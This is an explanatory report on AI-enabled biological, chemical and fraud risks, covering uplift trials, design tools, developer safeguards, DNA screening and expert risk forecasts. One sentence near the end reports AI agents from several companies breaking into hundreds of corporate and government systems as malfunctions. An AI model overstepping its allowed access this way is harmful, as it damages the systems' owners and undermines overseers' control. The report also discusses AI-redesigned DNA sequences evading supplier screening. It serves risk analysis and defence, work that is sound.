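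People with some scientific training may be more important than either of these groups, and there are many more of them than there are specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university-level training may benefit more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It adds that experts could use AI to move into a neighbouring field.

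The trials don't yet support this theory, though it is reasonable. Amazon's participants had roughly this level of training, and AI did not materially improve their biological plans. In the laboratory trial, previous experience of biology made no clear difference to how much AI helped, but the range of experience was narrow and the researchers could test this on only one task.

There is hardly any public evidence of this kind for experts. METR wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are expensive and difficult to recruit. Success is also harder to define for new research than for an established method, and the work would need stricter oversight. Even the laboratory trial with beginners cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

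### Chatbots and biological design tools

Biological design tools are specialised AI models that scientists use to predict how biological molecules behave or to design new ones. They learn from biological data instead of general text, and many can't hold a conversation. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes them as a different kind of threat from chatbots. They could speed up the development of drugs and vaccines, but someone might also use them to design new pathogens or get round existing medical countermeasures. Design tools could help specialists create something new, whereas chatbots mainly give more people access to what specialists already know.

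Beginners can't do much with these tools, which usually require expertise in both biology and computing. AI agents may lower that barrier by choosing and running the tools for the user. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that the agents could manage the first steps. The researchers did not show that an agent could complete a dangerous design, and they recommend testing for that separately.

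Such tests are easy to misread. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so their results reflect their safeguards more than their ability. Another agent lost marks largely over a trivial misunderstanding that a human user could have cleared up. Open-weight models did surprisingly well. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the meaning of results from such tests generally depends on design choices that researchers often leave undocumented. A failing score could reflect a weak model, a refusal or a badly configured computer.

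Legitimate research is moving quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). But a design is only a computer file until someone makes and tests the molecule, which still requires equipment and tacit knowledge.

Automation could eventually reduce those problems too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects AI agents to coordinate several design tools with automated laboratories, where machines do the physical work. In earlier demonstrations, AI systems planned and ran some experiments this way. A user of such a laboratory might need little manual skill. But the laboratory's owner could check customers and refuse suspicious work, so the risk would depend largely on who is allowed to use it.

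### What developers have done

AI companies tightened their safeguards in 2025, before anyone had shown that a beginner could make a weapon with AI. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before its release in May, the model gave beginners notable help in planning how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Several companies have since added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners develop chemical or biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The companies chose such a low threshold for acting because a mistake might be irreversible.

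GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, describes three measures developers can take besides trained refusals and monitoring. They can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, limit who gets access to the model, and test it before release. Removing the material may protect for longer than trained refusals because the model never learns it. But a user could try to teach the model that material later, and removing too much would make the model worse at ordinary science.

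Zhang and colleagues are pessimistic about current safeguards. Nearly 90% of the people who used AI in their study gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. But only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, so the figure mostly describes models from before the stricter protections. Many benchmark questions also look like ordinary biology, which a good filter should let through. The laboratory trial can't show how well the filters work either, because the researchers chose models with these filters switched off. This makes the trial's small effect more reassuring, since an ordinary user of the same models would have faced more obstacles.

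Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter a malicious user better than refusals. A user who is refused knows to try another approach, while a misleading answer wastes their time. The serious drawback is that a filter will sometimes flag a vaccine researcher as a terrorist. A false answer could then ruin an experiment or hurt someone, whereas a refusal would only inconvenience the researcher.

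Access limits are a less drastic alternative. Axios reported that Anthropic did not make protein design and some other research biology abilities generally available in its most capable model. Steph Guerra of RAND wants similar controls on data, so that only legitimate scientists can obtain the datasets most open to misuse. But checking identities takes time and could exclude researchers at small institutions or in poorer countries.

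In recent reports, companies are cautious about what their own tests can show. Reflection states that its November 2026 trial did not measure laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work, and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon added training and filters after the radiological result, and that the model then passed a repeat of the test. These disclosures are useful, but each company designed its test, ran or commissioned it, and decided what counted as passing.

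METR argues that developers should build safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them. Good filters take months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to reduce how many legitimate questions it blocks by mistake. METR also suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still reliable. This would work for a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards later, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

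### Controls on DNA and chemicals

Physical controls apply whichever AI model an attacker has used. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check both the customer and the requested sequence before making anything. A group of the larger companies has done this voluntarily since 2009. But because the checks are voluntary, a customer rejected by one company can try another.

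Governments have been slow to close that gap. In 2024 the United States told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen their orders, and Britain published voluntary guidance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the American rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed mandatory checks that December as part of a wider biotechnology law.

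AI design tools also make screening harder. Most screening software compares orders with known dangerous sequences, and a redesigned sequence may not match them. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that some AI-redesigned sequences had passed the companies' checks. They had warned the suppliers before publishing, and updated software caught most of the sequences but not all of them. The researchers worked only on computers and did not test whether the redesigned molecules would function.

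Chemical controls are older and stronger. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, two years after the subway attack, and 193 countries have joined it. Governments must declare and license work with the most dangerous substances, and international inspectors visit relevant sites. Many countries also restrict exports. Japan passed its own ban within weeks of the attack.

These rules work best for substances with few peaceful uses. Industry handles huge quantities of other toxic chemicals, and no government could ban them all, so governments have to rely on suppliers to report suspicious orders and on factories to guard their stock. The United States weakened that protection in July 2023, when Congress allowed a security programme for high-risk chemical sites to expire. The programme had required those sites to have security plans and had let them check staff and visitors against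 a terrorism watchlist.

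## How likely and how severe do experts judge these harms to be?

Criminals use AI for fraud and fake content every day, but a single case seldom hurts more than a few people. A biological weapon could kill millions, but nobody is known to have carried out a major attack with AI's help. Experts therefore have a lot of data on the smaller harms and almost none on the largest. In one study, experts estimated about a one in five chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. In another survey, the estimated chance of a global AI catastrophe by then was 1% or less, but that survey's definition of catastrophe required hundreds of times as many deaths.

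### Harms on record

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of incidents and hazards involving AI. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the monitor had about 2,700 records for 2024, 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 225 in 2024 to more than 575 in 2026.

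The records include deepfake fraud, impersonation and false content, along with disputes over automated decisions that involve no misuse. The conference's report also describes a deepfake video that circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election and falsely claimed that candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform took it down, and Connolly won.

The World Internet Conference rates the current harm from fraud, cyberattacks and false content as substantial. It found no similar series of biological cases. Its evidence on biological threats comes mainly from model tests and expert warnings, such as an April 2026 statement that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

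These totals measure news coverage, which can grow faster than harm. A deepfake that fooled nobody and a theft of $25 million may each count as one record. The monitor also misses most fraud. In 2025 the FBI alone received almost five times as many complaints mentioning AI as the monitor had records worldwide.

Journalists would almost certainly report a chemical attack that killed dozens of people, so the lack of such cases is better evidence than the fraud totals. But they can't report undiscovered preparations. Boko Haram had been using AI for years before Juelich's interviews revealed how much. The records are good enough to show that fraud and fabricated content are far more common than weapons cases, but not how fast any of them is growing.

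### How bad could it get?

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

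The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. An expert might put 20 points on minor harm, 50 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

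Experts estimated, on average, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new measures were taken, and that every risk had at least a 5% chance even with new measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that a 10% chance would be intolerable under most established systems for managing risk.

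Experts put the chance of catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks", which includes biological and chemical weapons, at 21%, or 12% with new measures. More experts (26.8%) named this risk among their three greatest concerns than any other. Deliberate disinformation came third, at 22.1%. Neither disinformation nor fraud was among the five risks with the highest average severity. "False information" was, with an estimated 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but that category covers AI systems that mislead people by accident, not deliberate misuse.

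The 21% covers malware, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons as well as biological and chemical weapons, whether used by armies or lone attackers. An expert who worried only about cyberattacks on power grids could have given the same answer as one who worried only about pandemics. The figure is therefore at most an upper limit on how likely the panel thought a biological or chemical catastrophe was.

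Another problem is that the definition of catastrophe treats a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally bad. This implies a value of $100,000 per life, while American regulators typically use more than $10 million, and it makes the financial threshold much easier to reach. An expert's estimate for fraud also depends on whether they add up losses over five years. At the 2025 rate of $20.9 billion a year, American losses would pass $100 billion in that time even if AI played no part in them.

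Combining the 18 figures would also be wrong. If each risk independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and one event could set off several. For example, a biological weapon made with AI's help could count under both weapons and "dangerous capabilities", a separate category for what AI systems can do.

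### A survey with a higher bar

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives each group's median answers.

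In one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a rough chance of 16% by that year.

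The forecasters most often expected that risk to come from an AI error in critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon or from transport accidents, so most of it has little to do with terrorists.

Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. If AI remains just a capable assistant, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rise to 1% and 10%. These estimates cover accidents and loss of control as well as misuse.

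| | Harm event | Delphi catastrophe | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | LEAP | Saeri and colleagues | LEAP |
| Deaths | At least 50 | Over 1 million | Over 10% of humanity |
| Alternative threshold | $100 billion in damage | Over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm to society | None |
| Deadline | End of 2050 | September 2030 | 2030 |
| Experts' estimate | 62% for AI of any kind | 21% for weapons and cyberattacks | 0.08% to 1% for AI of any kind |

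The two sets of experts may therefore disagree much less than it seems from their numbers. Someone could, without contradiction, expect a $100 billion cyberattack by 2030 and think it almost impossible that AI will kill 800 million people by then.

For fraud, the most useful forecast is LEAP's estimate of the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many forecasters cited deepfakes and personalised messages as reasons for the increase. But they expect losses to more than double from their 2025 level even if progress is slow, so they don't attribute most of the growth to faster AI. These forecasts may be too low, because reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025 and would reach nearly $84 billion in 2031 if they kept growing at that pace.

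### What would a first attack look like?

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, is about how such an attack might happen rather than how likely it is. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to find the likely causes.

Stephen Casper, one of its four authors, explained the reasoning to the Harvard Gazette. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) defines a major event as a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. The Tokyo subway attack would probably have qualified if AI had been involved, because it injured many people, but its 14 deaths are far below the Delphi study's threshold.

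Casper expects the harm to come mainly through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that AI companies and government institutes already test. He thinks the attacker will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. If a biological or chemical attacker got essential help from a well-protected closed model, that would be strong evidence against the second prediction.

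Investigators might struggle to find that evidence. They would have to establish which model the attacker used, which would be hard if the attacker ran it privately, and whether its advice made any difference. People could also disagree afterwards about whether the safeguards had been "poor", since a successful attack would make them look that way. The prediction would be easier to test if everyone agreed in advance what good safeguards were.

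### Who answers, and how

The Delphi panelists work on AI risk, and some had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through the channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. People who think the danger is trivial have less reason to spend three rounds estimating it. The experts also rated only risks in their own areas, where they may be especially worried. Only 84 of the 272 experts listed weapons and cyberattacks as an area of expertise.

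Averages can also misrepresent what most experts think. If nine people put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the average is nearly 11%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. Medians like those in the LEAP survey are less sensitive to a few extreme answers, but they can hide the views of a worried minority that may be right.

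Subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, but in the LEAP survey the superforecasters thought a harm event slightly more likely than the experts did. At least for events of that size, the concern isn't limited to people who have built careers on AI risk.

Agreement between these publications is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some contributors and so aren't independent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote CSER's 2018 report and the Delphi study, and co-led the World Internet Conference's report. Casper also co-wrote the Delphi study, and Juelich co-wrote the pre-mortem.

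The estimates are also becoming out of date. The Delphi panel finished before the large jumps in AI hacking ability in April 2026. The LEAP survey closed before the autumn's reports that AI agents from several companies had broken into hundreds of corporate and government systems. Those incidents were malfunctions rather than misuse, but knowing about them might well have changed some of the answers.

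### Forecasting something that has never happened

Forecasters normally learn from their mistakes. If it rains on half the days when a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, the forecaster soon finds out. Catastrophes are too rare for this. If the true risk over five years was 10%, there would be a 90% chance of no catastrophe in that time. If it was 1%, the chance would be 99%. We would therefore learn very little about which estimate was better from five years without one.

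Experts and governments have overestimated this kind of danger before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration was preoccupied with terrorists who might obtain weapons of mass destruction. In the years that followed, terrorists only experimented with crude versions that killed few people (Hummel 2026, *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*). The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is also sceptical of many predictions about AI.

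But past attacks are a poor guide if a new technology changes what attackers can do. The same article describes how the invention of dynamite in 1867 and faster ways of spreading news helped to create modern terrorism. Someone predicting the 1880s from earlier decades would have missed this. People disagree about whether AI is a comparable change for biological weapons, so the historical record alone can't settle the argument.

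### Are rough estimates still useful?

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the American government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter wants the government to require the same for the most severe AI risks.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) shows how this might work for a chemical or biological attack. The idea is to write out a specific scenario, beginning with how an attacker gets access to a capable model and whether the model complies, so that people can examine each step. In one underlying argument, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, suggests that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could give the skills to people who have only the motive. A sceptic can then say exactly where the argument fails, perhaps by citing the laboratory trial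 in which AI didn't help significantly more beginners finish the work. This is more useful than only comparing overall probability estimates, such as 1% and 20%.

A government that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide how much to spend on prevention, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were negligible. If an attack that would kill a million people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, enough to justify substantial spending. If the true chance is one in a million, the average falls to one death a year. Experts can't currently rule out errors of this size, so their figures are a weak basis for setting an exact budget.

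Some decisions depend less on the exact probability of harm. The World Internet Conference recommends choosing a response according to how quickly a harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it. For frequent harms that mostly affect one victim at a time, such as fraud, it recommends fast reporting, warnings and help for victims. For harms that could be widespread and irreversible, such as the spread of a pathogen, it wants developers to test models and add safeguards before releasing them.
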